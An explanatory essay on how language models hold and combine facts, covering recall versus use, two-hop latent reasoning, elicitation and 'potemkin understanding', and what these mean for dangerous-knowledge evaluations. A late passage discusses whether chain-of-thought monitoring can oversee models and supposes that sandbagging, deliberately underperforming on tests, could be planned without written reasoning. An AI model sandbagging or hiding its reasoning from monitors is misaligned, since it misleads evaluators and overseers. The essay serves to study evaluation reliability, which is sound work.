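# Recalling a fact and using it: what the difference means for dangerous-knowledge evaluations of AI models

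## What it means for a model to know a fact

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. The model learns facts in the process, on subjects from pop music to microbiology and chemistry, and some of them could help a person build a weapon. Companies and government institutes therefore test models for dangerous knowledge, often by asking questions and counting the right answers. How useful this count is depends on how a model holds a fact and what it can do with it, which a harmless fact can illustrate as well as a hazardous one.

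The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to distinguish knowledge that a model lacks from knowledge that it has but cannot access. There are at least six ways to check whether a model knows the fact, and a model can pass some and fail others.

| Test | With the Oasis fact | What a pass shows |
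|---|---|---|
| Completing a text | An encyclopedia article on the band, cut off just before the club's name | Encoding |
| Answering a direct question | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | Recall |
| Answering the reversed question | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Recall, starting from the other end |
| Choosing among options | Where did Oasis play their first gig? (with four clubs to pick from) | Recognition |
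| Taking a step in a longer question | On which street was the club where Oasis played their first gig? | Use |
| Guiding a decision | Plan a walk through Manchester for an Oasis fan (a good plan stops at the site of the club) | Use |

**Encoding** means that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold the fact. Calderon and colleagues test for it by behaviour. They give the model the source article up to the point where the answer should come, and they count the fact as encoded if the model gets it right more than half the time. They also switch off any written reasoning, so that the model cannot work the answer out from other things. **Recall** means producing the fact in answer to a direct question, without outside help. Here their bar is higher: the model must pass in both directions and in two phrasings each. **Recognition** means picking the right answer from given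 options. **Use** means getting something right that depends on the fact, when nobody has asked for the fact itself. (The longer question asks for the street because the city would be too easy. Anyone who knows that Oasis came from Manchester would guess it.)

Models that pass one of these tests do not always pass the others. On WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts that Calderon and colleagues drew from Wikipedia, strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without written reasoning. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question ran forwards and 74% when it ran backwards. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link in both directions and that only recall fails. The results also fit a more modest reading, in which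 a model given "Oasis" as an option can start from the band and check where it played, which is the forward question again.

Having a fact is different from being able to work with it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) described a chess player who can recite every maxim on demand and still plays stupidly. He called merely having knowledge "museum-possession" and being able to use it "workshop-possession". Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Knowledge How*), but on either view, reciting a fact differs from being able to apply it.

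### How the weights hold a fact

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a fixed stack of layers, each of which adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one token at a time and look up most of the facts.

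Their example is the Golden Gate Bridge. One can think of a list of numbers as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and inside the model one direction in that space represents the bridge. When an arrow with a strong component in that direction enters the right MLP layer, the weights add components in the directions for "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". On this account, the fact is a link in the weights from one direction to another. Real models are messier, because thousands of these links share the same weights and a single neuron rarely represents a single thing.

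Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, put the same idea into mathematics, and their version shows how a model could store a fact and still fail to produce it. Let *k* be the arrow for the query (Oasis's first venue), *v* the arrow for the right answer and *w* the arrow for any wrong one. An MLP, written *g*, stores the fact if

⟨g(k), v⟩ > ⟨g(k), w⟩ for every wrong answer *w*,

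where the angle brackets measure how well two arrows line up. The left side minus the right side is the margin. Any margin above zero counts as storage, however thin. But inside a working model the MLP never receives a clean *k*. The attention layers have to pick the query out of the surrounding text, and they pass on a slightly blurred copy.

To test how much the margins matter, Garcia and colleagues trained a small attention block to find a key among junk tokens, froze it, and added MLPs that already stored a full set of facts. The combined model still gave wrong answers when the margins were small, and became accurate only when they were well above zero. This is a toy system with synthetic facts, so it cannot settle why GPT-5 fails to recall a concert venue. It does show that an MLP can store a fact, by an exact definition, without the rest of the network being able to retrieve it.

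Models also don't seem to keep each fact in a single store. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested an open model, OLMo 3 7B, at 105 points in its training on simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. It tested each fact in six formats, including completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a fact the model could already retrieve in one format should be available in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the cases that could be tested, the model failed to retrieve the fact in the other format.

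They then searched four finished models for small groups of components that supported one fact in one format. In one of the models, for facts about official languages, switching off such a group cut performance on that fact in that format by 29–89%. Performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The search method rewarded separation, which is some reason for caution, and it covered only well-known facts. Still, if all formats had shared the same components, the search should have found no such groups.

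In that study, recognizing a fact was weak evidence that the model could recall it. This matters for dangerous-knowledge tests because many of them, including the widely used WMDP benchmark, are multiple choice. Facts that first appeared in a format requiring the model to produce the answer appeared on time in other formats in 40–90% of cases, compared with 3–42% for facts that first appeared in a format requiring only a choice (excluding true-or-false questions as the target format, where all the rates were higher).

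### Answering at once and writing out the steps

When a model answers at once, meaning that the first thing it writes is the answer, all its work on the question has to fit into its fixed stack of layers. Within those layers, it can do more than look up facts. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found an internal representation of Dallas being in Texas, which fed into another of Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model had combined two facts without writing out any steps, which researchers call latent reasoning.

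A **chain of thought** is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each token it writes is fed back in as input, so the model gets another pass through its layers with more information. This helps even with recalling a plain fact, though the reason is less obvious than for arithmetic or a question like the one about Dallas, because there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) traced the gain to two causes.

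Reasoning helps a model recall facts partly because it gives the model more computation. When researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The gain was limited, and on those questions very long stretches of filler did worse than moderate ones. Reasoning also helps because related facts prime the answer. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the name right. It also got the name right without reasoning when the researchers pasted in the list with the tenth king left out, but when they pasted in filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

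The drawback of priming is that the model may invent the facts it primes itself with. On the same set of questions, chains of thought whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Hard questions account for part of that difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question.

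Written reasoning may also retrieve facts from parts of the model that a direct answer doesn't use. Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components behind a fact in one format. For facts about the locations of landmarks in one model, direct answers in that format lost 20–72% of their accuracy, while answers after a chain of thought lost 12–30%. However, the written reasoning is not necessarily an accurate record of the model's internal computation. In one case, Claude described calculating a cosine, but Anthropic's researchers found no trace of any calculation in the network.

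A test result therefore depends on how hard the evaluator tried to bring out the model's best performance. This effort is called **elicitation**, and it can include letting the model reason, rewording the prompt, sampling several answers, and sometimes training the model further. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four newer reasoning models on trivia, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. They found that the models do not reason their best by default when recalling facts, although they don't need such an instruction for mathematics or coding.

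### What a score is supposed to estimate

A dangerous-knowledge evaluation tests, usually before release, whether a model has knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon. An unlearning audit checks whether a developer's attempt to remove such knowledge from a model worked. The main users of the results are developers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks that year. Most of these arrangements are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

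These people want to know about **usable capability**, meaning what someone or something can achieve with the model's knowledge. This includes both what the model can do by itself when an evaluator elicits it well and what a person can do while working with the model. A single score can overstate one and understate the other.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions about bread-making right when it answers immediately, and 88 when it has room to reason and a better prompt. The first score underestimated what the model can do. Now suppose a hundred people who have never baked use the same model. They don't know what to ask, they can't tell which answers are wrong, and no answer can give them the feel of properly kneaded dough, which is tacit knowledge (know-how that comes with practice). If twenty of them produce a decent loaf, and a few of those would have managed with a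 cookbook, then 70 was far too high as a forecast of success. These numbers are invented but plausible.

A test score can also overstate what a model knows, because guessing among four options gets about a quarter of the questions right. But a model that fails most of the test may still give a trained baker all the help she needs if she lacks only one piece of information.

To **overestimate** a model, or a person working with it, is to conclude that they can achieve more than they can, and to **underestimate** them is to conclude that they can achieve less. An auditor who asks about a fact in only one format and gets no answer may underestimate the model, and pass it even though it would state the fact in another format or after some written reasoning. Counting every sentence the model can still complete may lead an auditor to overestimate it, and fail a model whose remaining knowledge nobody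 could use. Overestimates lead developers to restrict or delay models that would have done little harm, while underestimates lead them to release models that can do a great deal of harm. The question is which error today's tests and audits tend to make, about the model and about the person using it, and whether questions that require several facts at once would reduce it.

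## Combining two facts that a model already knows

A **two-hop question** requires a model to combine two facts. For example, to name the street where Oasis played their first gig, a model has to recall that the gig was at the Boardwalk, and then recall which street the Boardwalk was on. The Boardwalk is the **bridge entity**, the item that connects the two facts but isn't named in the question. A model can get a two-hop question wrong because it doesn't know one of the facts, but models also get such questions wrong when they can state both facts on request.

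Press and colleagues proposed a measure of this failure in 2022, the **compositionality gap**:

compositionality gap = 1 − P(two-hop answer right | both single facts right)

Suppose a model faces 100 two-hop questions. When asked about each fact separately, it recalls both facts for 80 of the questions, and it answers 48 of those 80 correctly. Its gap is the share of the 80 that it gets wrong, which is 1 − 48/80, or 40%. The gap excludes the other 20 questions because the model can't combine facts it doesn't recall. Press and colleagues found a substantial gap in several models, including one with 175 billion parameters.

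Allen-Zhu and Li found that models have trouble with even simpler operations. They trained models on invented biographies, then gave them tasks such as classifying or comparing the facts. Saying which of two people was born earlier is one such comparison. Summarizing this work in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that models that could retrieve the facts flexibly still struggled with these tasks unless they first wrote the facts down.

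### Right answers without two hops

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts. The bridge in "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is John Lennon, but many web pages mention the song and Yoko Ono together, so a model can learn to go straight from one to the other. This is a **shortcut**, a way to reach the right answer without the knowledge or reasoning that the question is meant to test. A model can also guess correctly. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it may say the United States simply because she is American.

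One test set tries to rule out these routes. Its builders removed questions whose starting item and answer appear together in large collections of training text, as well as questions that models could guess or answer from part of the wording. Among the remaining questions whose individual facts they knew, the best models immediately answered about 80% correctly when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. The compositionality gap was therefore about 20% for countries and 95% for years, so a single figure for a whole model can hide large differences between types of question.

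The filter is imperfect because the developers of commercial models don't publish their training text, so outside researchers can't search it for the answers. Shortcuts and real reasoning can also coexist in the same model. The previous section described how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that the same analysis found shortcut paths alongside the two-step one.

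### Two-hop questions about invented people

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They wrote 693 triplets about characters in a fictional saga, each naming a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. No web page mentions Russ and Showing together, so a model that can say where Russ's spouse was born must have combined the two facts.

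They then fine-tuned four finished models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o), which means they trained them further on these facts. For 450 of the triplets, the "demonstrated" set, the training material contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once immediately. These examples gave the models a chance to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the "undemonstrated" set, the training material contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each question and answer came in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 pairs in all.

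The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the model seemed to give the correct city about the same probability as a city taken at random from another question.

The order in which the network stores facts might explain the failure. If a model looks up Russ's spouse in layer 20, but Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10, the name arrives too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in a workable order by luck, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into higher ones, but accuracy stayed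 at chance. They also tried rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity partway through its layers. It learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

The models did better in two easier settings. When both facts of a triplet always appeared in the same training document, Llama could answer some of the two-hop questions immediately. It may have done so without reasoning, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing lets the model learn a direct link between them. (The researchers always put the facts in their logical order, because models often can't recall a learned fact in reverse.) Llama also had some success without any training on the facts when the prompt contained them, mixed in with facts from ten other triplets.

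The best evidence of latent reasoning came from questions that mixed an invented fact with a real one. For example, Llama learned that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. It had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. To name the creator of her favourite language, it had to combine the two facts, and no shortcut could help because she doesn't exist. Over 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it could recall both facts for about 65% of the questions, it combined them in a little under a third of those cases, a compositionality gap of roughly 70%. With two invented facts, the gap was close to 100%.

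Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference. They suspected that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's two roles. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ's marriage, but to start from "Hay" as an input when it learns about Hay's birthplace. The output and input forms of "Hay" may differ enough inside the network that the result of one look-up can't start the next.

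### Where the second fact goes missing

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, worked out what goes wrong, at least in a small model. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on 40,000 facts about an artificial world, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The model saw every fact on its own. It also saw 273,600 two-hop examples, which drew on only 95% of the facts (the "practised" facts). It knew the other 5% (the "unpractised" facts) equally well, but had never had to combine them with other facts.

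This gives four kinds of new two-hop question, depending on whether the fact in each hop is practised. The table also includes a modified "looped" model, discussed below.

| Fact in the first hop | Fact in the second hop | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Reaches perfect accuracy | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Stays near chance | 97% |
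| Unpractised | Unpractised | Stays near chance | 84% |

Success depends only on the second hop. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at what the model would output if it stopped at each layer. The questions had the form "entity, first relation, second relation", as in "Russ, spouse, birthplace". By layer 5, the model had computed the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. In later layers, the final answer became more and more likely at the position of the second relation. The lower layers therefore perform the first hop, and the upper layers have to perform the second.

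The first hop works well even with unpractised facts. The researchers replaced the internal representation of a bridge entity in one question with a representation of the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this made the model answer wrongly. Later it still answered correctly after the swap, so it had come to represent the entity in the same way whichever fact led to it. This happened first with representations from practised facts and later with those from unpractised ones, and accuracy on the first two rows of the table rose at the same times.

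The weak point is in the upper layers, and it comes from how the model learns single facts. When a model gets the question "Hay, birthplace", the name Hay is part of the input, so the lower layers can look up the city. By layer 5 the answer is already there, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive a representation of Hay, together with the relation "birthplace", and have to look up the city themselves. They learn to do this only for facts that served as the second hop in training examples. For other facts, they can only output an answer that has already been looked up. Here it hasn't been, because the fact is stored in the lower layers, which the signal has already left.

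Zhang and colleagues then gave the upper layers extra practice with the unpractised facts, using internal representations as input instead of words. The extra training contained no two-hop examples, but the model got much better at the questions it had been failing, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. A more elegant repair is to loop the network, so that the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The signal then goes through the same layers twice, and the second pass can look up the second fact where the first pass would have found it. Looping also worked on natural-language facts from Wikidata, though less completely, with 62–66% accuracy when both facts were unpractised.

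This account would also explain the results that puzzled Balesni and colleagues. The model had never practised using the fact about Hay's birthplace as a second hop. But ordinary text must often describe Scala without naming it and go on to mention Odersky, so Llama had probably practised using the fact about Scala's creator, and only the invented first hop was new. That case matches the second row of the table, where even a standard model succeeds. The account would also explain why forcing the facts into the right layers didn't help, since the upper layers still learned the birthplaces from questions with the name in the input.

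The same limit appears in models trained on English sentences. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, each with a friend and an enemy. A small model could recall 97% of the single facts but got almost every question like "When was Yannick's closest friend born?" wrong. The researchers then added two-hop material about some of the people to the training text, in nine different formats. With the best format, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about those people. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy never rose above 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned associations for particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. They tested only models with at most 774 million parameters. They also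 leave open whether ordinary text, in which related facts often appear near each other, could provide enough two-hop material by itself.

Each further hop makes it harder to give a model enough practice. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on questions such as "Who is the teacher of this person's instructor?" In one of their artificial worlds, 20,000 two-hop training questions were enough for near-perfect accuracy, but three hops took ten times as many and four hops took a hundred times as many. This is mainly because the number of possible combinations grows with each hop. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible two-hop chains, 8,000 three-hop chains and 160,000 four-hop chains. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions in the chain, the model learned four hops from the original 20,000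 questions. A model also needs more layers for each hop, because it works through the bridge entities in order, from its lower layers to its higher ones.

### Does ordinary training teach models to combine facts?

In experiments with artificial worlds, researchers often train the model only on the answers to the questions. But language models learn to predict every word, including words that nobody could predict. After "the mother of Ann's", the next word could be "birthplace", "employer" or something else. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether training on every word changes what a model learns. They built two separate worlds of 500 entities, trained models on all the single facts from both, and gave two-hop examples from only one. The test questions came from the other world, so none of their bridge entities had served as a bridge in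 training.

In Zhang and Chen's tests, a standard eight-layer model and a looped one got at most 1.2% of these questions right, whether they trained on every word or only on the answers. Zhang and colleagues' looped model did well, but Zhang and Chen gave their models far fewer two-hop examples per fact, and they note that looped models can succeed with many more.

They then designed a looped model, called Baton, that feeds the bridge entity into the second pass in the same form as a word entering the network. Two of its three versions answered nearly all the questions when trained on answers alone. When trained on every word, one of these two never learned the task, while the other reached an average peak of 78% and then got worse as training continued, ending as low as 14% in some runs. During the decline it could still recall both single facts, but it again failed at the second hop. The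 researchers raised the peak to 93% by removing the part of the training signal that came from chance features of the particular training set, but accuracy still fell afterwards. A model can therefore learn to combine facts and then lose that ability while its score on single facts stays the same.

These are tiny networks trained in artificial worlds, and their results are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting how large models will perform. Zhang and Chen's models had a few million parameters. The largest commercial models were trained on text about most real entities in a great many contexts, which gives them practice that models don't get with invented characters.

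### What the largest models can do without writing

Large models have become much better at latent reasoning. A test from January 2026 chained well-documented facts that nobody would normally connect, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model is unlikely to have memorized the answers to such questions, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

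GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on the four-hop questions. The models clearly knew the facts. Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than Opus 4 but did worse on the multi-hop questions, got 99.7% of the single steps right.

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 had to start their replies with the answer, but they got these scores with help from a prompt that included worked examples and, after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300. Like the repeated "Let me think." in the previous section, the numbers only give the model more computation. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test's author started the reply for it and counted any answer that came with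 reasoning as wrong. The author estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

The same author also compared how well models look up facts in parallel and in sequence. In all 128 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 correctly added the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. They scored 89% and 86% on a larger set of such sums, but only 36% and 7% when they also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Looking up two facts at once is fairly easy for them, but a look-up that can't begin until another has finished is hard, as the experiments with small networks would suggest.

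OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can go further. In September 2026, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...* compared it with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them chains of facts. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each question identified the city differently.

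| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The study was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question and no error bars, and these questions are among those Subramani found most instructive. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. Astra also used no written reasoning, according to OpenAI's interface.

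Astra is also unusual on broader tests. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the best model was GPT-5.5, with a horizon of about 3 minutes, and that the horizon was doubling roughly once a year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used the same tasks and estimated Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly everything right on many of the tasks. Its gains were especially clear on tasks that need one step after another, including chains of look-ups.

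Nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra does this. According to press reports, it is a looped model. Looping would let it look up a fact in the early layers, then return to them and look up another. Subramani thinks this is a likely explanation. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) reports that Astra could follow chains of steps about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, although it seems to have used statistical tricks on some of the simpler tests. If both claims are right, the number of layers a signal passes through is a poor guide to how many facts a model can chain. Raschka notes that looping doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. It adds computation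 before each word, as a larger ordinary network would.

### What changes when the model can write

Written reasoning closes most of the gap. In the January 2026 test, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could reason first. It scored above 95% at every number of hops, including the four-hop questions that no model could answer immediately. Similarly, Balesni and colleagues found that accuracy on their invented facts rose from chance to good when the models wrote out the steps.

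The account of the layers explains why. Once a model has written "Russ's spouse is Hay", the name Hay is part of the text and enters the network at the bottom like any other word. The lower layers can then look up where Hay was born, just as they would if someone had asked. The upper layers don't need a copy of the fact, and the model doesn't need practice in using it as a second hop. Baton's designers built the same step into the network by turning the bridge back into a word between the two passes.

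The model still has to combine the facts that are now in its context. Allen-Zhu tested this ability on its own, with new models of up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and listed three more people, each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Everything it needed was in about a hundred tokens of text. A guess among the three years would be right a third of the time, and most of the models did little better. The 8-billion-parameter models with the ordinary transformer design reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text.

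That result is not evidence about facts stored in the weights, because the models had nothing to recall. The models had also been through only their basic training, not the further training that turns them into assistants. Larger finished models do the task easily. With the relevant facts in tables and the question repeated, Opus 4.5 followed two or three steps perfectly without writing them out, and four steps more than three-quarters of the time.

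A model can still fail to recall a fact when it is allowed to write out its steps. If it recalls each fact correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get about 64% of two-step chains right and 51% of three-step chains. A two-hop question makes the task easier, because whoever wrote it has already decided which facts matter and in what order. For example, if the question asks for the street of the club where Oasis first played, the model only has to recall the club and then its street.

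A test that forbids written reasoning is still useful. Balesni and colleagues wanted to know whether people can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, which would be much harder if the model could do all its important reasoning without writing it down. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, would take a model no more than about three hops. If so, current models may be able to plan it without writing anything down. But trivia questions are only a rough stand-in for such planning, and Balesni and colleagues suggest testing directly whether a monitor reading the chain of thought can catch a misbehaving model.

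Banning a model from writing before it answers can lead evaluators to underestimate its usable capability by far more than in the bread-making example. On the January 2026 questions, Opus 4.5 could combine the pairs of facts almost every time when it was allowed to write first, but judged by its immediate answers, it would have seemed able to combine fewer than a third of them. Auditors who ask a model two-hop questions after unlearning run the same risk, since a model that gives a wrong immediate answer may still know both facts.

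## Explaining an idea correctly and failing to apply it

A model can look up a single fact, such as where Oasis first played. But much technical knowledge consists of concepts and rules that apply to cases nobody has listed. The rule for a haiku (three lines of five, seven and five syllables) covers every possible poem. People who can state the rule can usually recognize a haiku and write a passable one, and examiners rely on this when they give students credit for a good explanation. In language models, explaining a rule is a weaker sign of being able to use it, though some of the best-known evidence exaggerates how weak it is.

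### Good definitions, bad examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake.

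To make this exact, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible definition or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, *S*, such that for any interpretation *f* that a human might hold,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

So a person who gets the keystone right understands the concept. But the keystone rules out only human misinterpretations, so a model might get it right and still go wrong elsewhere in a way that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

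"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, could apply concepts they could define. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had to classify examples of the concepts, generate new ones that met certain constraints, and edit existing ones so that the concept did or did not apply. In one case, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to write lines that rhymed. When asked about the lines, it recognized that they didn't rhyme.

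The **potemkin rate** is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. Like the compositionality gap, it leaves out cases where the model lacked the starting knowledge. In the classification task, a model that guesses is right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the share:

potemkin rate for classification = 2 × P(wrong answer | correct definition)

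A rate of 1 then means the model does no better than chance. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. Only the classification rate is doubled, so the models got 27.5% of the classifications wrong and 40% of the other two tasks wrong. The table gives the share of wrong answers without doubling, from the best model to the worst.

| Concepts | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
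|---|---|---|---|
| 12 literary techniques | 20–33% wrong | 17–67% wrong | 25–58% wrong |
| 9 game theory concepts | 9–27% wrong | 22–100% wrong | 31–51% wrong |
| 11 psychological biases | 31–41% wrong | 0–27% wrong | 0–64% wrong |
| All concepts, average model | 27.5% wrong | 40% wrong | 40% wrong |

### Are the application questions just harder?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes several criticisms. Students also memorize definitions that they can't apply, so a definition is a poor keystone even for people. The study has no human scores for comparison, and the doubling makes the numbers look worse than they are. (The post overcorrects, because it halves the rates for generating and editing too.)

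The missing human scores are the most serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks are not too hard for people, and they give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they chose those examples themselves, so the examples are weak evidence of how often people would fail the other tasks. Some tasks look hard. In game theory, a model might have to construct a game in which every payoff is a different number and one player's equilibrium strategy uses a given probability. Many students who can define an equilibrium would probably get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all the game theory generation tasks, though it classified 82% of the game theory examples correctly.

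With psychological biases, the pattern was reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an acceptable example every time, but it got 31% of the classifications wrong. It was classifying posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The answer key was the majority vote of three psychologists, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements about messy cases. If the model didn't really understand these biases, it should have had trouble writing examples too.

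The good definitions plausibly come from memorized text. The definition of a haiku appears many times in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce it like any other familiar passage. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gives this explanation some support. The models in that study showed good knowledge of the terms and could detect when one appeared in the wrong context, but they could not reliably judge whether a definition was correct. They overlooked missing parts and rejected some correct definitions for made-up reasons.

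Adding a few examples to the keystone did little to fix the problem in a simulation by Mancoridis and colleagues. They required a model to define a concept and classify some examples correctly before they credited it with understanding, and its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

They also ran a test that needs no human scores or expert answer key. A model wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged its own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgments conflicted with its earlier answers about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But the rate was only about 5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, and a low rate doesn't show that a model is right, because it can be consistently wrong. DeepSeek-R1 made fewer mistakes than its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3 when classifying game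 theory examples (9% against 24%), but more when editing across all concepts (52% against 36%).

On a broader version of the test, the reasoning models did no better than the others. Each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong, by the test's standard, about a third of the time. But in some trials the model had deliberately put a subtle error into its answer before grading it, so the figure partly measures how well it detects errors.

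### Medical facts and medical judgement

A definition and an application can differ in difficulty, so it helps to test the particular fact that each application depends on. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) did this in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, using short reports about patients and clinical trials. In one report, 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with a cream. The model had to decide whether the report implied, contradicted or left open the statement that the cream speeds up healing. The statement doesn't follow from the report, because there was no comparison group and the wounds might have healed anyway.

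For each report, the researchers also wrote two true-or-false statements about the underlying fact or rule, one correct and one incorrect. For example, one correct statement said that the result doesn't prove the cream works because there was no comparison group. Each of the four types of reasoning had ten reports, and six models responded to every item ten times, with and without written reasoning. The table shows their average results.

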